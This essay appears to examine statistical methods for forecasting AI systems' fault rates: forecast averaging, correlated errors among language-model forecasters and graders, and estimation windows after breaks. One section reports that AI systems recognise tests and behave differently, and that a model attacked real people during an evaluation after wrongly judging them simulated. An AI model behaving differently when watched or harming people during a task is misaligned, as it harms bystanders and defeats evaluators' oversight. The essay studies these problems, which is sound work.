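Squared error makes averaging look useful even when the forecasts don't bracket the true value. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 6 and 8 have squared errors of 16 and 4, a mean of 10, while the averaged forecast of 7 has a squared error of 9. Using 8 alone would have been much better, with a squared error of 4. The averaged forecast scores better than the mean because squaring penalises large misses more heavily, and with two forecasts the difference is always a quarter of the squared distance between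 them. Any study that compares the squared error of an averaged forecast with the mean squared error of the individual forecasts will therefore find that averaging helps, unless the forecasts are identical.

If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, two forecasts bracket the truth half the time when their errors are uncorrelated, a third of the time when the correlation is 0.5, and about one time in seven when it is 0.9. A shared bias makes bracketing rarer. If the shared error for a fault is twice the standard deviation of the residuals, two forecasts bracket the true rate less than one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues write that bracketing rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

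### When correlated errors are only outcome noise

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasters haven't made the same mistake. Suppose two forecasters both know that an event has a probability of 0.5, and both forecast 0.5. If the event happens, each has an error of −0.5, and if it doesn't, each has an error of +0.5. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the effective number of forecasts is 1, even though neither forecast could be improved.

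Measured against a yes-or-no outcome Y, which is 1 or 0, the error of a forecast F has two parts:

F − Y = (F − p) − (Y − p)

Here p is the true probability, and F − p is the forecaster's mistake. The other part, Y − p, is outcome noise with variance p(1 − p). This noise is identical for everyone who forecasts the same event, so it raises the measured correlation between their errors even when their mistakes are unrelated.

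Suppose p is 0.5 and two forecasters make independent mistakes about it, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their measured errors have a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 and a covariance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.96. Averaging the two forecasts halves the squared mistake, from 0.01 to 0.005, even though the high correlation makes the second forecaster look almost worthless. The total squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.255, because nearly all of it is noise that no forecaster could remove.

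Which of these numbers matters depends on the use. The second forecaster adds little to a bet on a single event. But if a developer wants the success rate over thousands of tasks, the outcome noise mostly cancels, while any mistake that runs in the same direction across the tasks remains. Similarly, nobody could have foreseen some of the shocks to growth, so a correlation of 0.80 among economists overstates how far they share avoidable mistakes.

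Noise is easier to separate from forecasting mistakes for AI systems than for economies, because an evaluator can run a system on the same task many times. Comparing forecasts with the success rate over 20 independent runs, instead of a single result, cuts the noise variance to a twentieth. For rates counted in live traffic, the evaluator can estimate the noise variance from the count and subtract it from the variance and covariance of the forecast errors. In the example with two forecasters, this leaves a covariance of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is correct because their mistakes were independent.

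Outcome noise also doesn't affect the disagreement between forecasts, because Y cancels when one forecast's error is subtracted from another's. A developer can therefore calculate before release how much averaging will lower the squared error compared with the typical single forecast. For two forecasts, the reduction is a quarter of the squared distance between them, as in the bracketing example. However, the developer can't estimate the floor from disagreement, because twelve assessors can agree closely and all be wrong.

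### What makes behaviour forecasts wrong together

Broomell and Budescu trace agreement among human experts to common data, similar training and similar methods. Forecasts of AI behaviour have close equivalents.

Many predictors learn from the same evaluations. If a developer fits ten predictors to one set of tests that contains no long conversations, none of them can learn about a fault that appears only after fifty turns. This error affects only some faults, so it raises A, and using ten different algorithms reduces only B. Adding more tests to the common set may not make the predictors any more independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges agree more when they all see more of the same information. Each forecast may well improve, but averaging them then adds less.

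Graders cause a shared error that can go unnoticed. Suppose a grader catches 80% of faulty replies, both in the old data and in live traffic after release. The forecasts and the measured rate are then too low by the same proportion, so the forecasts look accurate even though the true rate is a quarter higher than the measured one. If the developer switches to a grader that catches 95%, the measured rate rises by 19% with no change in behaviour, and every forecast built on the old labels is too low compared with the new measurements.

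A panel of graders helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a minimum error rate for combinations of language models that give yes-or-no answers. The derivation assumes that a hidden score decides whether each model errs, and that these scores are correlated because the models share a hidden difficulty. If each model is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them, combined in the best possible way, would be wrong 12% of the time if the correlation is 0.5 and 19% if it is 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues note that models of the same family tend to share training data and ways of failing, so a panel from a single developer is a poor choice.

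Some methods that otherwise look very different, such as OpenAI's simulation and the persistence forecast, rely on past traffic. If a new group of users arrives after release with requests that rarely appeared before, both forecasts miss the change. They disagree when the model changes but not when its users do, so agreement between the forecasts gives a developer little information about the risk from new users.

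The last cause is that AI systems increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a system recognises 60% of test prompts and shows a certain fault half as often when it does. The fault rate in tests is then 70% of the true rate, and every forecast built on those tests is 30% too low unless past data include the same effect. A learned predictor can correct for the effect only if it stays constant, which seems unlikely for newer models. Monitoring after release may not reveal the whole gap. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

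A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and Anthropic has tried to measure when recognition does make a difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its behavioural audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that the company says little about the direction or size of the effect.

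A system that suspects a test can behave worse as well as better, so forecasts based on tests can be too high as well as too low. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows the first case. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated recreations of the situation in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so the belief that it was in a test cannot explain all of its behaviour. If such a belief makes some faults rarer and others more common, the resulting error belongs partly in A, and raising every test-based forecast by the same factor would not remove it.

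## How far the errors of language models coincide

Developers can now ask language models for behaviour forecasts, and asking ten models is hardly more work than asking one. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests eleven language models on forecasting AI training runs, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) examines whether they can predict the results of machine learning experiments. Language models also usually grade the replies that developers use to calculate misbehaviour rates. How much another model helps depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the models already in use, and several research groups have measured these correlations.

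### Thirty answers from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how much is gained by asking one model the same question repeatedly, using Fermi problems, questions about quantities that one can only estimate. They put 529 of these questions to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected 2.51 million answers, about 350 per question from most models. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and capped each error at 5 to keep a few absurd answers from dominating the averages.

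Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions, and was off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%.

The shared error here is a model's average error on a question across all its attempts. It accounted for a median of 90.6% of the error variance. Averaging the logarithms of thirty answers from the same model therefore reduced the absolute error by only 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at most. If each answer's error had been given a random sign, which keeps the sizes of the errors but removes their common direction, averaging thirty answers would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

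Apart from the average error they shared, the thirty answers were nearly independent. Once the model's average error on the question in that run was subtracted, the errors of two answers from the same team had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging failed because the answers clustered around a wrong value.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the typical crossover at about two million. This trend explained a median of only 17% of their shared error. Mistakes in the answer key also explain little of it. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as doubtful, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5%.

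Debate between copies of a model did not help. In the second and third rounds, each copy saw its teammates' answers and could revise its own. In teams of five, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared changed by only 0.9%. Debate and averaging together gave an error 2.1% lower than that of a single answer, at fifteen times the cost. Copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. A developer could therefore mistake the copies' agreement after debate for accuracy.

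A software fault garbled some of the answers that teammates saw. Leaving out the affected teams did not change these results, but Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debates between different models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes one study in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

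Raising the copies' sampling temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, changed the team error by at most about 1%.

### Mixing models in the Fermi study

The errors of two single answers had a correlation of 0.59 when the answers came from different models and 0.91 when they came from the same model. Under the formula for the effective number of forecasts, thirty answers from thirty different models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and thirty answers from one model would be equivalent to only 1.10.

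Fortuna and Bertalanič scored all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. The median mixture had an error 6.3% lower than the average of its members' own teams, so mixing did more than repeated sampling. But no mixture was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. (When they used the median answer instead of the average, one mixture out of the 4,928 was.)

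Across questions, the average errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.83. At that correlation, an equal average of two forecasts beats the better one only if the other's typical error is less than about 9% larger. The second most accurate model's error was about 12% larger, so averaging it equally with the most accurate model would probably not have helped. In mixtures of five models from this group, avoiding inaccurate models mattered far more than finding models with different errors. A mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error of its members and only −0.10 with how strongly their errors correlated.

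### Agreement on wrong answers

In the Fermi study, models from the same family were hardly more alike than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for family resemblances in much larger groups of models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company HuggingFace, with 349 models, and Stanford University's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

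When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

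Other things being equal, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only one of the two where this could be checked. Accurate models agreed more even when they had different developers. On Helm, the regression predicts agreement of about 60% for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation better. The same improvement on HuggingFace adds only about 5 points. Replacing a panel's weak models with strong ones from several companies may therefore make its remaining mistakes more alike.

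Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and good models would choose the same answer in both cases. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often two models err on the same question, so it cannot go into the formula for the effective number.

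In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. It would have been a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues also stress that 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer although voting cannot recover it. That figure is weak evidence for their conclusion, because 15 models guessing independently at random would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

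Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received or to a ruling more recent than their training data. Choosing different models would not have fixed these errors unless they had access to outside sources. A behaviour forecast has the same problem when every model lacks the same fact about the new system.

### Panels of graders

Agreement matters even more in grading, because a developer often has no answer key to check the graders against. In the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models. An older model that grades a better successor could therefore mark some good replies as wrong.

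*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of models helps. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent given the correct label and the difficulty of the item. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

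More sophisticated ways of counting the votes hardly helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's pattern of errors closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the main set and clearly better on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, the best judge varied between sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on the second set, with 84.2%, but scored 68.3% on the main set, below the panel's 72.0%. Kohli's comparison favours the single judge because a developer would not have known in advance which judge would do best on each set.

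Correlated errors distort a measured rate most when the fault is rare. Suppose two graders each wrongly flag one good reply in 1,000, and a developer counts a fault only when both flag it. If their mistakes were independent, false alarms would add only 0.1 per 100,000 replies to the measured rate. At a correlation of 0.39, false alarms would add about 39 per 100,000, which is more than GPT-5.4's measured rate of calculator hacking. Nobody has shown that graders of rare faults have errors this strongly correlated, but even a correlation of 0.05 would add about 5 per 100,000.

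### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events are closer to a developer's task because nobody knows the answers yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. At the mean correlation of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlations don't measure this shared bias.

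However, Spiro measured each error against an outcome of 0 or 1, so the correlation includes outcome noise. The combined forecast of humans on Metaculus, which gives some idea of the size of this noise, had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If all of the 0.084 was noise, subtracting it from the variances and covariances leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' avoidable mistakes. The three models would then be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This correction is rough because the human forecasters may have known things that the models could not.

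The questions had already closed, and the models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training. On 27% of the questions, all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions the mean correlation was 0.78, so this obvious kind of leakage did not produce the correlation. The models are now old, and they were prompted to reply with only a number. Forecasting systems that search for evidence and reason about it could make less similar errors, or more similar ones if they all find the same articles.

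Errors can still be correlated when people are added to the group. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about real events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the success of new ventures in which combining the best human evaluator with the best language model gave a less accurate ranking than the model alone.

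Other kinds of models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that averaging 28 models of infectious disease brought an improvement of 34%, compared with the 97% expected if their errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated. The gain was still large, even though the models shared much of their error.

### When ensembles improved forecasts

Several studies of language models found useful gains too. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered the same questions. In each group, they looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest one. They scored forecasts by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

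| Way of combining two weaker models | Pairs at least as good as the strongest model | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6% | 66% |
| Weights learned from past questions | 28% | 96% |

With learned weights, 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one pair that matched or beat the strongest model. This count favors pairs, because each group had about 70 of them and the researchers identified the successful ones from the test results. The 28% is a better guide to what a forecaster could expect from a pair picked at random. But the researchers also identified the strongest model from its test score, which makes it harder to beat.

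The last column is more useful to someone who has two models and does not know which is better. Even a plain average was at least as good as both models in two thirds of the pairs.

The learned weights did not have to add up to one, so they could lower both forecasts when both models answered "yes" too often, as Spiro's models did. Peng and colleagues found that adjusting each model separately generally did not explain the gains. But they split the questions at random into one half for learning the weights and one for testing them, so both halves came from the same period and the study did not test the weights under a distribution shift. Developers also rarely have hundreds of past outcomes from which to learn such weights.

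Larger groups of models added little. The number of groups with a successful combination was 11 for two models, 12 for three and 11 for four or five, which is roughly what one would expect if the models' errors are strongly correlated.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined the forecasts of 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. According to Peng and colleagues, learned combinations beat both the individual models and the classical averages in that study too, and disagreement between the models was an important source of the gain. A method trained on many outcomes can learn which model to trust when they disagree, whereas a plain average handles every disagreement the same way.

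### Choosing members whose errors differ

If additional models mostly repeat the errors of the first, one can try to choose models for what they add to the team. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, with each team limited to five forecasts per question. The forecasts could come from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting. They tested 101 possible teams on 113 Metaculus questions, using a score on which a forecast of 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100.

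The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok with the best alternative worsened the score by 1.7 points, even though Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They report that the best team never took all its forecasts from one model, but it could not have done so because their rules allowed at most three forecasts from any model. They measured diversity by how much the forecasts differed, but a model can differ from the others simply by being wrong more often. Grok's contribution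 is more convincing because its score was close to the other models' scores.

This may also explain the apparent conflict with the Fermi study, where differences between the models' errors hardly mattered. In the study by Aitchison and colleagues, all five models scored within a few points of each other, so how well a team did depended mainly on how similar its models were. The Fermi models differed widely in accuracy, and an equally weighted average could not make up for a weak member.

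Turkmen and colleagues propose a selection method that starts with the most accurate model. It then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. On yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions, the method's first five choices were GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. The selected five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate.

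Lower correlations across model families explain why models from several developers helped. Turkmen and colleagues estimated the correlations between the hidden scores in their model of errors. On the medical questions, they were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On a general knowledge test, they were higher, at about 0.8 within a family and 0.6 to 0.7 across families. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the correlations averaged 0.90, and selection brought only modest gains.

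Favouring models mainly because their answers differed worked badly. A rival method that penalised similar answers more heavily chose GPT-4.1-nano, one of the least accurate models, as its third member, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. In one run GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9%, so even the best selection of five improved on it by well under one percentage point. The method also used almost 6,700 questions with known answers to estimate what each model would add. A developer with 20 kinds of fault and a few past releases could not estimate this reliably, and would do better with a simple rule, such as taking one good model from each of several developers.

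### From general questions to AI behaviour

No study has measured how strongly language models' errors correlate when the models forecast an AI system's behaviour. The correlations on other tasks vary a good deal. The last column of the table gives the effective number of forecasts from an unlimited number of equally correlated models.

| Study and task | Mean error correlation between models | Limit on the effective number |
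|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, objects in containers | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| Spiro, future events, noise included | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Fermi problems resemble behaviour forecasts in that the answer is a quantity and the ratio of the estimate to the truth matters. But their true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, which leaves room for enormous shared errors, while GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates span only about two orders of magnitude. The second row is the closest match in range. Its models estimated how many objects a container held, with true answers from 13 to 382. The correlation was lower there, and one model, gpt-oss-20b, cut its error by 22% by averaging thirty of its own answers. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 questions. All 14 models tested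 also overestimated on average, and the correlation does not include this shared bias, so 2.7 is too optimistic as a limit.

The Fermi models were mostly small and ran without extended reasoning or access to outside information. Stronger models would make smaller errors, but the leaderboard results give no reason to expect those errors to be less alike. Giving the models different evidence seems more promising, because two models that read the same system card would probably both miss most of what it omits. One model could see the new system's replies to old conversations, for example, while another saw only the rates measured for earlier releases. Their errors would then have partly different sources, as with the simulation and persistence forecasts.

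Results on grading should apply more directly, because the task is nearly the same. But Kohli's judges chose among two or three labels on items where people often disagree, whereas graders of AI behaviour look for rare faults in long conversations. These graders may agree more on obvious cases and less on obscure ones.

The forecasts of training runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* are the closest existing work to behaviour forecasting. Skill varied more between stages of training than between most models at the same stage, so most of the models found the same stages hard. The results also show the risk of relying on one model's record. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both had skill scores of 0.65 on fine-tuning runs, but on reinforcement learning runs GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35 and Gemini −0.15. A developer who had chosen Gemini for its record on fine-tuning runs would have done better on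 the reinforcement learning runs by averaging the two models' forecasts, since an average is never worse than its typical member.

Developers could measure the correlation by asking several models to predict fault rates before a release and comparing their errors afterwards. One release would give only a rough estimate. With 20 independent kinds of fault, an estimated correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the most that combining the models' forecasts could be worth would range from just over one to almost five independent forecasts.

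## Choosing how much past data to calibrate on

When forecasts all rely on the same outdated data, averaging them cannot remove the resulting error, but choosing better data might. How much old data to keep depends mainly on how much the process has changed and how much data has come in since.

### How many old observations to keep

Suppose a developer measures a fault rate every week. There are n measurements since a structural break and m from before it, and the break changed the average rate by d. Each measurement has independent noise with variance 1, so d is in units of the noise's standard deviation. The developer estimates the current average as the plain mean of all n + m measurements. A share m/(n + m) of them is off by d, which gives a bias of md/(n + m), and the variance of the mean is 1/(n + m). The expected squared error is therefore

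(md/(n + m))² + 1/(n + m)

If the developer predicts next week's measurement instead of the average, outcome noise adds 1 to the error for every window. The table shows the error for n = 10 without that noise.

| Old measurements used | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
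| 10 | 0.053 | 0.113 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.216 | 0.836 |

After a break of 0.5, using two or three old measurements works best but reduces the error by only 10%, while using a hundred makes the error more than twice as large. After a break of 1, using one old measurement barely changes the error, and using more increases it. A break of 0.1 is small enough that using a hundred old measurements removes more than four fifths of the error.

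Setting the slope of the error with respect to m to zero gives the best share of old data in the window:

m/(n + m) = 1/(2nd²)

With n = 10 and d = 0.5, the share is one fifth, which gives m = 2.5. If 2·n·d² is 1 or less, every extra old measurement helps, so the developer should use them all.

Sometimes the choice is between keeping all the old data and dropping them. Keeping them gives the smaller error if d² is less than 1/n + 1/m, which is the variance of the difference between the new and old averages. Old data therefore help only when the break is smaller than one standard error of that difference. The usual statistical test detects a break only when the two averages differ by about two standard errors, so many breaks are large enough that keeping the old data increases the error, but too small to detect reliably. With 10 new and 100 old measurements, a test would detect a break of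 0.5 only about a third of the time, even if the developer knew when to look for it.

The right window also depends on how common the fault is. If a fault occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies, the number of faults in a weekly sample of 100,000 has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so d = 0.5 corresponds to a change of about 3 per 100,000, or 8% of the rate. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies, d = 0.5 corresponds to a change of 50%. Developers can therefore keep old data on rare faults after percentage changes in the rate that would make old data on common faults useless.

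### When the break is hard to find

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derived this trade-off for regression models in general. They showed that including some data from before the latest break can improve the forecast, especially if the break is small or recent. The usual advice had been to fit a model only to data from after the break. The best amount of old data also depends on whether the noise changed. If the old measurements in the example with d = 0.5 had a noise variance of 0.25, the best number to include would rise to four. If their variance were 4, including even one would increase the error from 0.100 to 0.118. This matters for old safety tests, which may have used fewer prompts and so produced noisier rates.

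The formula requires the date and size of the break, which forecasters seldom know. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore simulated series of 100 observations in which the effect of one explanatory variable changed by half ("small") or doubled ("large"). One method estimated the date of the break and used only later data. Another, cross-validation, set aside the last 25 observations, tried every possible starting point for the window, and chose the one that best predicted those 25. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a model fitted to all the data.

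| Break | Later data only, date known | Later data only, date estimated | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.017 | 1.032 |
| Small, after observation 25 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| Small, after observation 75 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.828 |
| Large, after observation 25 | 0.702 | 0.719 | 0.730 |
| Large, after observation 75 | 0.369 | 0.400 | 0.559 |

Not knowing the date of the break loses little of the possible gain when the break is large, because a large break is easy to find, but it loses almost half for the small, late break. Cross-validation does poorly after the large, late break because it needs 25 observations for scoring and at least 10 for fitting, so its window cannot start after observation 65 and always includes some data from before the break.

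When the break's date and size were estimated, the trade-off formula usually did slightly worse than dropping all data from before the estimated break. For the small, late break, its relative error was 0.876, compared with 0.863 for dropping the earlier data. A forecaster can avoid choosing a single window by averaging forecasts from several. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, found that this worked better than using a single window for all but the smallest breaks.

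In simulations by Eklund and colleagues, a fixed window of only 20 observations improved forecasts after a large break but worsened them when there was no break. A window of 60 was safer, raising the typical error by only 2% without a shift and lowering it by 7% after a shift of 0.8 in a series' level.

### A window that adapts to the data

Instead of committing to one length, a forecaster can compare windows and lengthen them until the old data start to disagree with the new. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method of this kind for estimating how well a model performs now. It doesn't need a date for the break, and it allows the process to change in every period. It works as follows:

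1. For every window length k, average the results from the latest k periods.
2. Calculate a noise allowance for each average, which shrinks as the window grows.
3. Compare each window's average with that of every shorter window. Subtract both noise allowances from the gap, and count anything left over as bias. The largest such remainder is the window's estimated bias.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance.

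For a window with B results, the noise allowance is

s√(2 ln(2/δ)/B) + 8R ln(2/δ)/(3(B − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the results, R is the range of values they can take and δ is a small probability of error. In their experiments, Han and colleagues set R to zero and δ to 0.1, which leaves about 2.4 standard errors.

For example, suppose a developer grades 1,600 tasks a week. The system succeeded on 70% in each of the last three weeks and on 85% in each of the three weeks before. With the same settings, the method gives these figures, in percentage points:

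| Weeks in window | Success rate | Noise allowance | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 76.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 77.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

The method correctly chooses three weeks. With only 400 tasks a week, the noise allowances would double, the estimated bias of the four-week window would disappear, and the method would choose four weeks, making the estimate almost four points too high. With small samples, the method can partly miss even a 15-point drop.

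Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's error is within a modest factor of the lowest sum of bias and noise that any window could have achieved. After a single break, the method does about as well as if the forecaster had known when the break happened. If the average drifts by up to Δ per period, with one observation per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3). If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

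One version of the method, which chooses among several prediction models, was compared with fixed windows of recent validation data on two tasks. The first was to estimate the share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. The second was to predict apartment prices in Dubai, where the market changed more abruptly over 192 months.

| Validation window | Preprint topics, squared error × 1,000 | Dubai prices, squared error |
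|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive window was never the best, and on the preprints its error was about 40% higher than that of the best fixed window, which was 64 periods long. But the 64-period window was among the worst for apartment prices, and a forecaster would not have known this in advance. A fixed window of 16 periods would have matched the adaptive one in both tasks, so these two datasets are weak evidence for the more complicated method.

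Related methods use a simpler rule. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) starts with the choice between using only the latest data and pooling them with all earlier data, and its rule is to pool unless there are signs of a harmful shift. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies this principle to financial risk by choosing the longest window that shows no significant shift compared with any shorter one. This rule has the same weakness with small samples, because the chosen window can include a shift too small to be significant.

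### How quickly test results go out of date

The best evidence on how fast evaluations of language models become outdated comes from the study by Thomas and colleagues. They collected 12 datasets of dated examples, covering tasks such as classifying patents, answering questions about the news and finding the causes of software vulnerabilities. The datasets range from about 4,000 to about two million examples. They tested 13 open models, six of them also in a "thinking" mode, which they counted as separate models for a total of 19.

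The researchers grouped the scores by year or month and tried to predict each period from earlier ones. Errors grew steadily with the age of the evaluation, and there was no age at which old results suddenly became useless. The largest errors grew most. The error that the worst tenth of predictions exceeded was 2.5 percentage points higher for four-year-old evaluations than for one-month-old ones.

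They then compared several forecasting methods. The historical mean gives all past scores equal weight, as an ordinary benchmark score does when it pools examples from many years. Exponential smoothing gives older scores less weight. Chronos-2 is a model pretrained to forecast many kinds of time series. The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts, with scores scaled so that 1 is perfect. The last column shows a separate test on LiveCodeBench, using published results for 28 models on 1,055 coding problems released between May 2023 and April 2025.

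| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.0308 | 0.0216 | 0.155 |
| Linear trend | 0.0276 | 0.0153 | 0.085 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.0209 | 0.0137 | 0.091 |
| Persistence | 0.0200 | 0.0174 | 0.085 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.0194 | 0.0134 | 0.088 |

With yearly data, persistence was almost as good as Chronos-2, and exponential smoothing was slightly worse than both. With monthly data, smoothing was clearly better than persistence. The trade-off between bias and noise probably explains the difference. Several of the datasets have 10,000 examples a year. At a success rate of 70%, the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.5 percentage points for a yearly score and 1.6 for a month with a twelfth as many examples, so a one-year window is long enough to keep the noise low but a one-month window is not.

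On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, scores changed so much that noise hardly mattered, and persistence had the lowest error, 45% lower than the historical mean's. After the researchers grouped related models into 20 families, a one-month-old result had an error of 0.082, compared with 0.187 for a year-old result.

Models may have seen the older problems during training, which would make their early scores too high. In a comparison limited to problems released after each model's training data ended, persistence still had 39% lower error than the historical mean. The reduction averaged 37% with an equal number of problems from each month. However, the method needs 12 months of history before its first forecast, so LiveCodeBench leaves at most 12 months to predict.

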